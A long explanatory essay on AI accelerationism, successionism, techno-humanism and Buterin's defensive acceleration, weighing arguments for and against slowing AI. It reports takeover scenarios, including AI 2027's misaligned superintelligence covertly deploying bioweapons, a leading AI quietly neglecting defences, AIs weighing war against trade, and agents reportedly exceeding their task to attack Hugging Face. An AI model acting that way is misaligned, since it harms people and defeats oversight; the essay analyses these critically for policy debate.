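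The New Atlantis describes how some people in technology, disillusioned after the 2016 American election, turned to Land and to the blogger Mencius Moldbug, whose writings helped start the neoreactionary movement. Neoreactionaries see progressive democracy as a disguised oligarchy and want a return to monarchy. Most techno-optimists would find that repellent, and a person can share Land's expectations about AI without sharing his politics.

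The founders of e/acc put a similar expectation in much more cheerful terms. Their notes of 2022 draw on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which starts from a well-established result. When a small system, such as a cluster of molecules, changes and releases an amount of heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, the probability of that change compared with that of its exact reverse is

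P(change) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is 10 times kT, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore hard to undo. England suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, may for this reason drift into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and giving it off, and that this might help to explain how life began.

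The e/acc founders extend this idea from molecules to civilizations. They think the universe favours civilizations that capture and use more energy, and that we should join in by building more intelligence, biological or not. The physics doesn't establish this, because the formula compares a change with its own reversal, not one civilization with another. England's account of how life began is also still a hypothesis.

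Even if the universe did have such a tendency, that wouldn't mean we ought to help it. Ageing is a natural tendency too, and few accelerationists think we should promote it. Energy use is also a strange measure of a good future, since a galaxy full of paperclip factories could use far more energy than a galaxy of happy villages. The founders might answer that in practice using more energy makes people better off, as it usually has. But then they would be judging the future by what it does for people, and they would have to care who was left to benefit.

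### Sutton, Mechanize and the claim that nobody can stop it

Richard Sutton is one of the most accomplished researchers to welcome AI as a successor. He helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from rewards, and shared the Turing Award in computing for that work. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for succession rather than resist it.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton explained why he thinks this is inevitable. He argued that no government or organization speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can impose a common plan. He expects researchers to eventually discover how intelligence works and to continue past the human level. Over time, he thinks, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He allows that these beings may be AI-enhanced humans as well as AIs, and he thinks we could be as proud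 of them as parents are of their children.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the last step of Sutton's argument. They agree that capabilities will keep increasing but deny that power must follow. Human history gives them some support, because the most intelligent people have seldom ruled. But differences in intelligence among people are tiny compared with the gap Sutton has in mind between people and AI. His argument is also only a prediction. Someone could accept every step and be horrified by the conclusion, so Sutton still needs a separate reason to welcome it.

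The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, go further and claim that the course of technology as a whole is largely fixed, a view called technological determinism. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that people discover technologies much as explorers discover land, and that an invention tends to appear soon after it becomes possible. Inventors have often made the same invention independently at about the same time, and civilizations with no contact each developed farming, cities and writing. The founders conclude that AI will eventually replace human labour whether or not any particular company helps.

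These examples show that it's hard to prevent an invention forever, but they are much weaker evidence about when it arrives or what people do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject technological determinism, point out that a backlash against nuclear power severely limited its use in many countries. A determinist could answer that those countries had coal and gas, whereas nothing else can substitute for AI that can do any job. But that limits the claim to very useful technologies without substitutes, and history has few of those to test it on.

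The two sides are closer than they seem on whether governments could keep AI from spreading. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it. They think limits on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such bottleneck and rival states can match the leading systems within months. But the invention of AI does not settle what access people give an agent, which decisions they leave to it or who is liable when it does harm. People can still make those choices, which matter a great deal for whether they stay in charge.

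Determinism also fits awkwardly with a call to accelerate. If one company's efforts make no difference, there is no urgent reason to join it. If they bring AI forward by a year, then people can influence the timing, and others can choose to use that year to make AI safer.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued on moral grounds for developing AI sooner, mostly in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He emphasizes people alive now, many of whom will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. As a rough calculation, about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so if AI could prevent every death, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone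 who thinks delay does almost nothing for safety could reasonably agree with Barnett.

Most people concerned about existential risk would count future generations too. Barnett replies that an AI takeover differs from an asteroid strike because the AIs would remain and might build a civilization with value of its own. He doubts that this civilization would be much worse by impartial standards than one run by humans, who spend most of their resources on themselves and their families.

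He would also like the law to let AIs own property and make contracts. AIs could then get what they wanted by working and trading, and would have less reason to fight. Suppose AIs could lawfully have a share s of the world's wealth. If they fought instead, they would win everything with probability p and otherwise get nothing, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the wealth. They would do better by keeping the peace as long as

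s > p(1 − d)

AIs with no rights would have no share of the wealth in peacetime, so even a small chance of victory would make fighting attractive. If they could have 30% of the wealth and a war would destroy 20%, they should prefer peace unless their chance of winning is above 37.5%. This is a good argument for giving AIs something to lose. But if they became strong enough to win 95% of the time, they would need more than 76% of the wealth to prefer peace. The arrangement might avoid a war, but people could still lose most of their influence.

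Barnett's proposal is more moderate than Land's vision. He hopes people will remain in the economy as owners and get richer by trading with AIs, but he does not think the long-run value of the future depends on humans staying in charge.

### The argument for succession, premise by premise

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to replace humans as the leading intelligence. Its supporters don't all reason alike, but a strong version of the argument runs as follows:

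1. What makes a life valuable does not depend on its species or on what its body is made of.
2. Future AIs could have more of whatever makes life valuable than humans do.
3. Preferring a future that belongs to humans is therefore a bias, similar to preferring one's own race.

If all three are true, we have no good reason to resist being succeeded. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) defends a version of this conclusion. It argues that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, with little sacrifice on our part, we should let them take our place.

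Many of the argument's opponents accept its first premise, that AIs can have valuable lives. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would matter even though the machine is made of silicon. But it doesn't follow from the premise that any particular AIs will have valuable lives.

The trouble with the second premise is that it is only about what AIs *could* be like. Companies select AI systems for usefulness, and the competition Land describes would select the systems that were best at growing. Neither process selects for happiness, or even for consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a society full of technical marvels in which nobody is conscious, and he compares it to a Disneyland without children. Such a society would be worthless by the successionist's own standard.

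This difficulty remains however many successors there are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they would feel nothing, a 25% chance that they would be happy, and a 25% chance that they would be equally miserable. The expected value of their experiences is zero whether there are a billion of them or a trillion. These probabilities are invented, and a successionist may have reasons to be more hopeful. But she needs to give them, because greater intelligence is not a reason to expect greater happiness.

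The second premise would also support creating such minds carefully rather than letting whichever AIs win take over. People who stayed in charge could study consciousness first and then create AIs that were likely to flourish. As Barnett's doubts about human altruism suggest, people might never do this. But people have at least sometimes made sacrifices for strangers and animals, and we know much less about what unplanned successors would do.

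Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first, which is the charge in the third premise. The philosopher Bernard Williams replied to a similar accusation in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us, and thought humans could reasonably take their own side. Someone who saves her own child before a stranger's isn't making a mistake about how much the stranger's child matters. The comparison with racism also leaves out that racism harms people who already exist, while declining to create a successor harms no one.

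A successionist may answer that loyalty has limits and doesn't justify giving up a vast number of better lives. But impartial ethics also gives grounds to object, because it counts the interests of everyone alive today, most of whom presumably want to keep their homes, their freedom and some say in the future. Parents who are glad to be succeeded by their children would still object if the children threw them out of the house. Shiller's condition that succession must do us little harm matters for the same reason. It might allow humanity to dwindle over many generations as people freely chose to have fewer children, but it rules out a violent takeover.

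### Why a successionist needs a different argument

A successionist can't defend the rule of AI with the optimist's claim that free people tend to improve the world, as judged by human values. That claim is about what people do when they are free to decide, and under the rule of AI, AIs would make the important decisions. And if human values are only a local prejudice, they aren't the right measure of success.

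The historical evidence doesn't support her view either. Vaccines and electric light count as progress because people wanted to stay alive and to see after dark. Nordhaus's finding that most of the gains from innovation go to the public is good news because people benefit. None of this shows that the same process would produce something valuable if it served other beings or no beings at all.

She could try a more general claim, that any agents who trade freely tend to get more of what they want. AIs might then improve the world by AI values, as people have improved it by human ones. This is coherent and may be true, but it gives people a reason to welcome the result only if they already accept the argument for succession or if AI values are close enough to their own, which was the point of Ngo's objection.

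Freedom also creates a problem for successionists. In the five steps of their argument, optimists treat people's choices as the best guide to what is good for them. If people were free to decide, many might refuse to be succeeded by AI, and a consistent optimist would have to respect that. A successionist can call the refusal a bias, but she is then claiming to know better than those people, which is what optimists criticize planners for doing.

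## Techno-humanism and defensive acceleration

Some people accept most of what both the optimists and their critics say. They want what Andreessen wants, a richer world that free people shape for themselves, but they don't expect invention and markets alone to produce it once AI can make decisions. To reach that world, Ngo would have us learn far more about minds, institutions and values, while Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would speed up some technologies and not others.

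### Ngo's techno-humanism

Ngo borrowed the name "techno-humanism" from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who used it to mean upgrading human beings so that their actions and values still matter in a future dominated by AI. Ngo thinks re-engineering brains is a long way off, so he wants to upgrade people's knowledge first. In his view, people understand machines and prices but not minds or values, and this ignorance underlies poor political decisions, misaligned AI and fragile societies.

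He compares civilization to a teenager. As a toddler it fell over constantly and came to little harm, but now it drives fast and could kill itself. The car is already accelerating, so he would rather work on the steering wheel and the brakes. In practice he proposes:

- studying the motives of AI systems, which should help developers build more trustworthy ones and may teach us about our own minds
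- running experiments online in how people can decide things together, such as prediction markets (where people bet on future events) and delegative democracy (where voters can lend their vote to someone they trust)
- using game theory and the theories of voting, networks and bargaining to redesign politics, starting with better voting systems
- designing ways to check the knowledge that AIs produce, so that science doesn't fill up with results nobody can repeat

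Ngo takes hope from economics and evolutionary biology, which each explained many facts with a few ideas, and from Wikipedia, which succeeded beyond expectations. His proposals seem useful, but understanding people better also makes it easier to manipulate them. For example, propagandists could use a theory of what changes voters' minds just as well as reformers could. The knowledge may also come too late to help us steer the first powerful agents. Ngo himself compares slowing AI progress to braking before a sharp bend.

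He takes the harm of slowing down seriously. He notes that the RTS,S malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials, and blames the World Health Organization's precautions for six of them. He weighs such losses against the risk to humanity's entire future, which is far larger on paper. But he distrusts that arithmetic because people have often used it to justify tyranny, and he wants people to be extremely careful before letting it override principles like individual liberty.

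Ngo challenges optimists to be more ambitious and try to improve things that have always resisted improvement, such as the quality of political decisions. He also tells them to have more faith in progress, because growth has survived thousands of years of setbacks and a somewhat slower AI industry won't end it. He thinks techno-humanists need to describe a future that people would fight for, and to remember how often people have underrated both technology and freedom.

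Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, uses the same name for something closer to classic techno-optimism. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which he began publishing in instalments in 2024, he argues that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human life, well-being and agency. Crawford uses human values to explain why progress is good, whereas Ngo uses them as a standard that progress might soon stop meeting. One of Ngo's readers cited Crawford as evidence that techno-optimists were already humanists and didn't need a new movement. That describes many optimists fairly, but we can't infer from their good intentions what AI agents will do.

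### Why Buterin treats AI as an exception

Buterin replied to Andreessen's manifesto a month later with *My techno-optimism* (2023), in which he says that slowing almost any technology makes him uneasy. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the world wars are only dips in the chart. But he credits progress to deliberate effort, not to Andreessen's "techno-capital machine". For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because concern about the climate led companies and governments to fund decades of research.

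Buterin makes an exception to his optimism about technology for AI, because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours, rather than one more tool. A nuclear war or a pandemic would leave survivors to rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence might not. He also doubts that a friendly one would leave us much to do. When he asked people which fictional future with superintelligent AI they would like to live in, they most often named the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels. Buterin sees the humans in those books as pets, because AIs called Minds run everything and the human heroes mostly carry out tasks for them.

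He also fears people with too much power. He observes that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and worries that 500 people, or five, could one day control a country in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about rulers who no longer need soldiers and officials. This fear makes him reluctant to put AI in the hands of a single trusted organization, which some people in AI safety have suggested doing.

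In nine polls, Buterin asked his social media followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed for ten years or monopolized by one group. A majority chose delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the polls. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are likely to dislike central control. A survey cited by Big Think is better evidence of distrust, at least in the United States. In 2025 only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 73% in 1958.

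### What d/acc asks of a technology

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, usually short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" refers to differential technological development, an idea from effective altruism. Its supporters try to influence which technologies arrive first, so that people have a vaccine platform, for example, before anyone can easily make new viruses.

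Buterin favours technologies that make defence easier compared with attack and that don't require people to hand more power to a central authority. He thinks these two qualities support each other. Where attack is easy, people look for a strong protector and may never get back the power they give it. Switzerland could leave so much power with its cantons partly because mountains made it hard to invade.

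In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains what would go wrong if people dropped one part of the programme. If they spread technology widely but neglected defence, they would live under constant threat of catastrophe. If they defended themselves through central control, they might end up with something like a scenario he quotes, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video for machines to inspect. If they tried to halt progress, they would lose its benefits, and whoever cheated would get ahead.

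Many of Buterin's examples come from biosecurity. A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing by 3 and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to bring even measles, whose reproduction number is usually put at 12 to 18, down to 1 or less.

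Those factors are rough guesses, and the result depends on nearly everyone having the protection. If it covers only 70% of the occasions on which people would infect one another, transmission falls to 0.3 + 0.7/18 of its original level, or about 34%. A disease's reproduction number would then drop from 2.5 to 0.85, and it would die out, but a disease that started at 15 would drop only to about 5 and keep spreading fast.

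In computing, Buterin distinguishes cyber defence, where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, from info defence, where they may not. One example of cyber defence is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to let you prove you are a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen. A website could use it to keep out bots without collecting anyone's name. For info defence he likes Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X. Its algorithm favours notes that users from across the political spectrum approve, so a large faction can't get its preferred notes to the top by numbers alone.

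### Liability and a pause button

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They said his plan would be fine if we had fifty years, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, they argued, speeding up defence isn't enough, and somebody also has to slow the development of dangerous AI. Buterin proposes two measures in response in his January 2025 essay.

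Buterin prefers legal liability to detailed regulation, which he thinks goes out of date too quickly. SB 1047, a failed California bill, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but by the time he wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. Under liability rules, people could sue if AI harmed them. He would put responsibility on users first, because they decide what the AI does and, if liable, would want tools that follow their intentions closely. Since some users are poor or anonymous, he would also hold developers responsible, along with deployers, who offer AI as a service. He also suggests liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

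Liability works best for damage that a company can pay for. Suppose a company with $50 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but because the company can't pay more than it has, its expected bill is at most $500 million. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Buterin also accepts that liability does little to restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

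If he became convinced the world needed something stronger, he would want a "soft pause", meaning the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One version would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware but not consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could switch off a rival's data centres and leave their own running.

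That equality is the best feature of the scheme, since it makes exemptions for armies difficult. But all three bodies would have to sign, so any one of them could stop most of the world's AI. This would give a few officials a lot of power under a programme intended to spread power out. The scheme also wouldn't affect hardware without the chip. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

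Buterin has remained cautious since. In July 2025 he still wanted to slow superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. The following month, ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025) reported his view that humanity isn't good enough at aligning its values to ensure that such AI benefits everyone. In February 2026, HODL FM quoted him as favouring a positive direction over "undifferentiated acceleration". That spring, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated e/acc co-founder Guillaume Verdon on whether people can or should steer AI.

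### Telling defence from attack

Nielsen likes d/acc because it doesn't treat any one aim, such as speed or safety, as overriding all the others. But he expects it to be very hard to classify technologies as offensive or defensive. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. Even a vaccine could count as offensive if the test is whether a group can use the technology to kill people, since a group can kill people by withholding it. Buterin concedes that some cases are unclear and compares defence to freedom, which is still worth having even though people argue about what it includes.

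Whether software that finds security flaws helps attackers or defenders can depend on who uses it and when. Buterin expects it to favour defenders eventually, because programmers will run it before releasing their code and fix what it finds, leaving attackers nothing to exploit. He admits that in the short term, a superintelligent bug finder that only attackers have would find many flaws. If the advantage takes ten years to shift to defenders, a hospital that can't afford to replace its old computers might be vulnerable throughout.

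Other technologies are easy to classify as defensive. Better ventilation is hard to misuse, and a mask protects its wearer regardless of a hostile government's intentions. So d/acc is a good guide for a donor choosing between air filters and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It is much less useful for judging a general-purpose AI model, which can help either a bank or a thief find security flaws in the bank's software.

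Nielsen's deeper worry is about what he calls recipes for ruin, simple and cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover some eventually and that superintelligence would speed this up. If 10 million people could follow such a recipe, and each had only a one in 100 million chance of trying it in a given year, there would be about a 50% chance that somebody would try it within seven years.

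In his later essay on wise optimism, Nielsen notes that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what else exists. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is immune. This supports d/acc, since people who develop the defence first may never face the recipe. But some recipes might be impossible to defend against. He thinks the only protection from those may be never to learn them, and d/acc can't provide that because it is a programme of building things.

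### When one AI is far ahead

Defence also needs time to catch up with attack. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which defence doesn't get enough time. In one ending, a misaligned superintelligence secretly infects most of humanity with a dozen biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

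Buterin replied that the scenario gives astonishing powers to one AI and almost none to anybody else. In it, people cure cancer and ageing by 2029, but their cities apparently can't detect a new virus. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install air filters. He doesn't claim that humans would win cleanly, but he thinks an AI already in a comfortable position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of at least partly failing. He adds that defence would require local security forces the AI didn't control, computers it couldn't all hack at once, and a public it hadn't persuaded to leave itself undefended.

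In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of that reply, Kokotajlo (2025) asked who would build the defences if every superintelligence were misaligned. The leading AI could run impressive defence projects but quietly neglect the few that would stop it. Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested asking human experts for their own list of the most promising defences and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubted that the AI's owners would agree on what an omission meant. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why, if defence naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

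Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about whether a six-month lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that it would be, while Davidson thought it would matter little if an AI still needed years to build factories and robots. The size of the advantage depends on the speed of progress. If the capabilities of both AIs double every four months, the leading AI is 2.8 times as capable as one six months behind. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. Air filters might protect against the leading AI in the first case, but it would be foolish to rely on them in the second.

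Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore opposes both a race to build a single dominant AI and the assumption that open-source AI is always bad. But keeping several AIs roughly equal is hard. Nielsen notes that in information businesses, one company often ends up with most of the market. Buterin has seen the same tendency in Ethereum, where it took deliberate effort to reduce one program's share of the network from over 70% to under 45%. Even a balance among AIs would not protect people if all the AIs were misaligned and cooperated with each other. Defence can give people more time and limit the damage from one bad system, but it does not remove the need to solve alignment.

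### Merging with AI

Buterin doesn't think people can keep giving orders to machines far more intelligent than themselves. Like Hendrycks, he expects those who insist on human control to lose out to competitors. His long-term answer is for humans and AI to become closely connected. He would begin with tools that an artist and an AI use together, continue with brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps end with people's minds running on computers. If a person contributes to every step of a decision, he argues, the AI has less opportunity to do something nobody wanted. In February 2026 he again warned against "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AIs, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026).

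An interface could reduce the delay in communicating with a computer from seconds to milliseconds, but it would not make the person think faster. Buterin imagines an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do. If its human partner took ten seconds to consider a plan, the AI would wait the equivalent of nearly three hours of its own thinking time. A competitor that left out the human would have a large advantage, which is the same problem Buterin finds in ordinary human control. Changing the brain itself might solve this, but it is uncertain how much of the person would remain.

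Nielsen doubts that merging with AI would give most people more control. He can in principle rewrite his open-source web browser, but in practice he uses what its makers give him. If the same were true of a device in your head, you would depend on its makers far more. A superintelligent assistant might rewrite it for you, though Nielsen thinks that even describing what you want takes great skill, as it does for a film director. He also warns that brain interfaces could create new ways for people to misuse power, even if they help against a rogue AI.

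His more hopeful example is chess, which computers play far better than we do, yet people still run the world championship and compete in it. This shows that being outperformed doesn't always mean losing control. But chess players can exclude computers from their tournaments, while a company has no such rule to protect it from rivals that use AI.

### What people have funded and built

Most of the work that Buterin cites began before he named d/acc. In 2021 he received a large windfall of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, which funded two organizations. CryptoRelief first responded to the Covid crisis and then supported medical research in India. Balvi has funded ultraviolet light for disinfecting air, air-quality monitoring, cheap rapid tests, the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of epidemics. Balvi requires its projects to be open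 source.

The d/acc name has brought people together. A d/acc day at an Ethereum conference in November 2024 covered security, biology and public debate, and ended with a *d/acc closing panel* (2024) of Buterin, Hanson and Dourado. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First created a programme called def/acc, which 80,000 Hours promoted alongside its interview with Buterin. We can learn little from these early steps about whether defence is gaining on attack. Buterin acknowledges that the leading projects in most of his areas, including vaccines and brain interfaces, are still proprietary.

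Nielsen thinks the main obstacle is money. Safety benefits people who don't pay for it, so markets provide too little of it. He argues that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Noah Smith has a similar worry about research in general. Nielsen complained in 2023 that Buterin hadn't explained how to change the market.

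Buterin has responded by designing new ways to distribute donations. In quadratic funding, which he helped to develop, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, as far as a central fund can afford to top them up. A project would therefore receive $10,000 if a hundred people gave $1 each, but only $100 if one person gave $100. This rewards broad support, but essential projects can lose out to more popular ones if few people know about them. In his newer method, deep funding, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their answers to thousands of other cases.

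These methods may well allocate money better than a committee would. But they only divide up an existing fund, and Balvi's money came from a memecoin.

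## The dispute over slowing AI, in argument and in American politics

People can pay for air filters and vaccines without deciding whether AI companies should slow down, but governments have to decide, even if only by doing nothing. Techno-optimists object to slowing AI mainly because they believe that delay causes deaths and that limits on technology give power to whoever enforces them.

Andreessen has the first objection in mind when he describes deaths that faster AI would have prevented as a form of murder. Amodei (2026), who wants to slow AI down, illustrates the same objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he recalls that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. Both sides accept that delay can kill people, but they disagree about whether it can also save people, and how many.

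Andreessen explained the second objection in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" with an analogy to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was harmful, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they profited from illegal sales. In his analogy, sincere AI safety campaigners are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are heads of AI companies who hope regulation will protect them from competitors. He has a point, since a company with a hundred lawyers can handle a complicated rule more easily than a start-up with ten employees, but the companies' motives for supporting regulation don't show whether AI is dangerous.

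### Dynamism and stasis

Virginia Postrel generalized the worry about power in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), contrasting dynamism, a world of constant creation and competition, with stasis, a world of stability and control. The left and right are each divided between the two. In the 1990s, for example, opponents of free trade included conservatives worried about sovereignty and left-wingers worried about social justice. Supporters of stasis want detailed rules for each new situation, and they expect people with new ideas to justify them to a board or commission.

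Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, applied this contrast to AI in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025). She argues that it makes little sense to call people in AI safety anti-technology or afraid of risk, as critics usually do, because the ones she knows adopt new technology early, admire the industrial revolution and like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. But she thinks some of their favourite policies are stasist.

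Many people in AI safety long assumed that it would be safer to have fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, because a few projects could coordinate more easily and governments could monitor them. Some want to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous AI in few hands. In 2023, part of the field also pushed for requiring licences to train the most advanced models. Helen Toner helped run two workshops on how licensing might work, and the conclusion was that it wasn't feasible, at least at the time.

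Toner's least favourite example is Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that would destroy civilization. He argues that protecting ourselves from some black balls would require constant surveillance of the whole world. Toner replies that if black balls are real, we are probably doomed anyway. She suspects that many dangerous technologies are closer to grey, because the harm they do depends on how society handles them. She also complains that people who propose drastic measures against black balls seldom seem to care how bad those measures would be if no black balls existed.

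Toner still regards advanced AI as a threat to dynamism, which she thinks includes human agency. A busy economy in which AIs invented and traded while people were dead or powerless would not qualify as dynamic, but preventing that outcome by concentrating power on a massive scale would also fail to preserve dynamism. She admits she doesn't really have solutions, but she thinks several existing proposals fit Postrel's rules for a dynamic society, which include letting people act on their own knowledge, protecting criticism and competition, and making commitments enforceable. Under these proposals, companies could disclose more about their models, outside auditors could check companies' promises, the law could protect whistleblowers, and developers could release models openly, with some extra caution about the most advanced.

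These measures might not be enough if AI progresses very quickly. Dynamism depends on trial and error, and Postrel's rules call for commitments that last. Cars spread over decades, which gave people time to invent traffic lights, driving tests and insurance. If AI gave people new abilities every few months, a rule might be obsolete before anybody learned whether it worked. A dynamist could then have good reason to slow AI down, to give people more time to learn from their mistakes.

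Power can also become concentrated without safety policy. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress in the most advanced AI. They reached that position without needing a licence.

### Two proposals for limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent some kinds of AI altogether. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he distinguishes three qualities in AI systems: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with one or two of them can be very useful. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining all three at a high level, because such a system could replace people instead of helping them, and nobody knows how to control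 one that is much smarter than we are. He expects AI tools without this combination to bring most of the benefits people hope for.

Aguirre would enforce the limit mainly through hardware. Governments would track large concentrations of computing power and ban training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Developers who combined the three qualities would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. A single system could still use as much computation as 100 to 10,000 human brains, by the estimates Restrepo cites. The caps would also become less effective as programmers learned to do more with the same computing power, unless governments kept lowering them.

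Postrel would presumably call Aguirre's aim stasist, since he wants to rule out one kind of future in advance. But a fixed cap is less stasist than a licence. Everyone knows the limit, it applies equally to all, and nobody below it has to ask a board for permission. Enforcing the cap is more troubling, because somebody would have to monitor the world's data centres, as they would under Buterin's soft pause.

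Amodei wants AI companies to keep developing AI, but more slowly. He still believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Two developments in 2026 changed his mind about speed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" to work on alignment.

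His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can see whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the first step alone. Amodei acknowledges that parts of the second step are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law often bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the United States in the meantime.

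Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and some readers took the essay for marketing. Others thought it asked for far too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse. But he objects that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence leads others to race too, and that even the standards it hopes they will copy are badly inadequate.

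### What a year of delay costs

This report's own rough calculation about Barnett's case for speed also shows that people are likely to disagree about how much delay would reduce the risk of extinction. Even if AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, an assumption that strongly favors the optimists, a year's delay that reduced the probability of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points would save more of the 8.2 billion people alive today than would die because of it.

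Whether a year's delay could achieve that depends partly on how big the risk is. Amodei puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the delay has to remove about 7% of that risk to be worthwhile, and if it is 25%, only 3%. If it is 1%, as Belrose and Pope estimate, the delay has to remove nearly three quarters of it, which would be hard to do in a year.

The right length of delay also depends on how quickly people can make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If each year of work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the first year reduces it by 4 percentage points, and waiting is worthwhile for eight years, after which the yearly reduction falls below 0.7 points. If each year halves the risk, four years are enough. But if each year removes only a fiftieth, the first year reduces the risk by just 0.4 points, and it would be better not to wait.

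In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) objected to people who imagine building AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If the chance were fixed, delay would lead to deaths and achieve nothing, no matter how high the risk.

The calculation probably greatly overstates the harm of delay, because AI would not end death overnight and medical researchers could keep using existing models while companies took longer over new ones. But it also leaves out any other ways AI would improve people's lives, which delay would postpone. Counting future generations, or outcomes short of extinction such as permanent disempowerment, would greatly strengthen the case for caution. The calculation also assumes that delay carries no risks of its own, but during a pause a more reckless country could take the lead, or a pandemic could strike that AI might have stopped.

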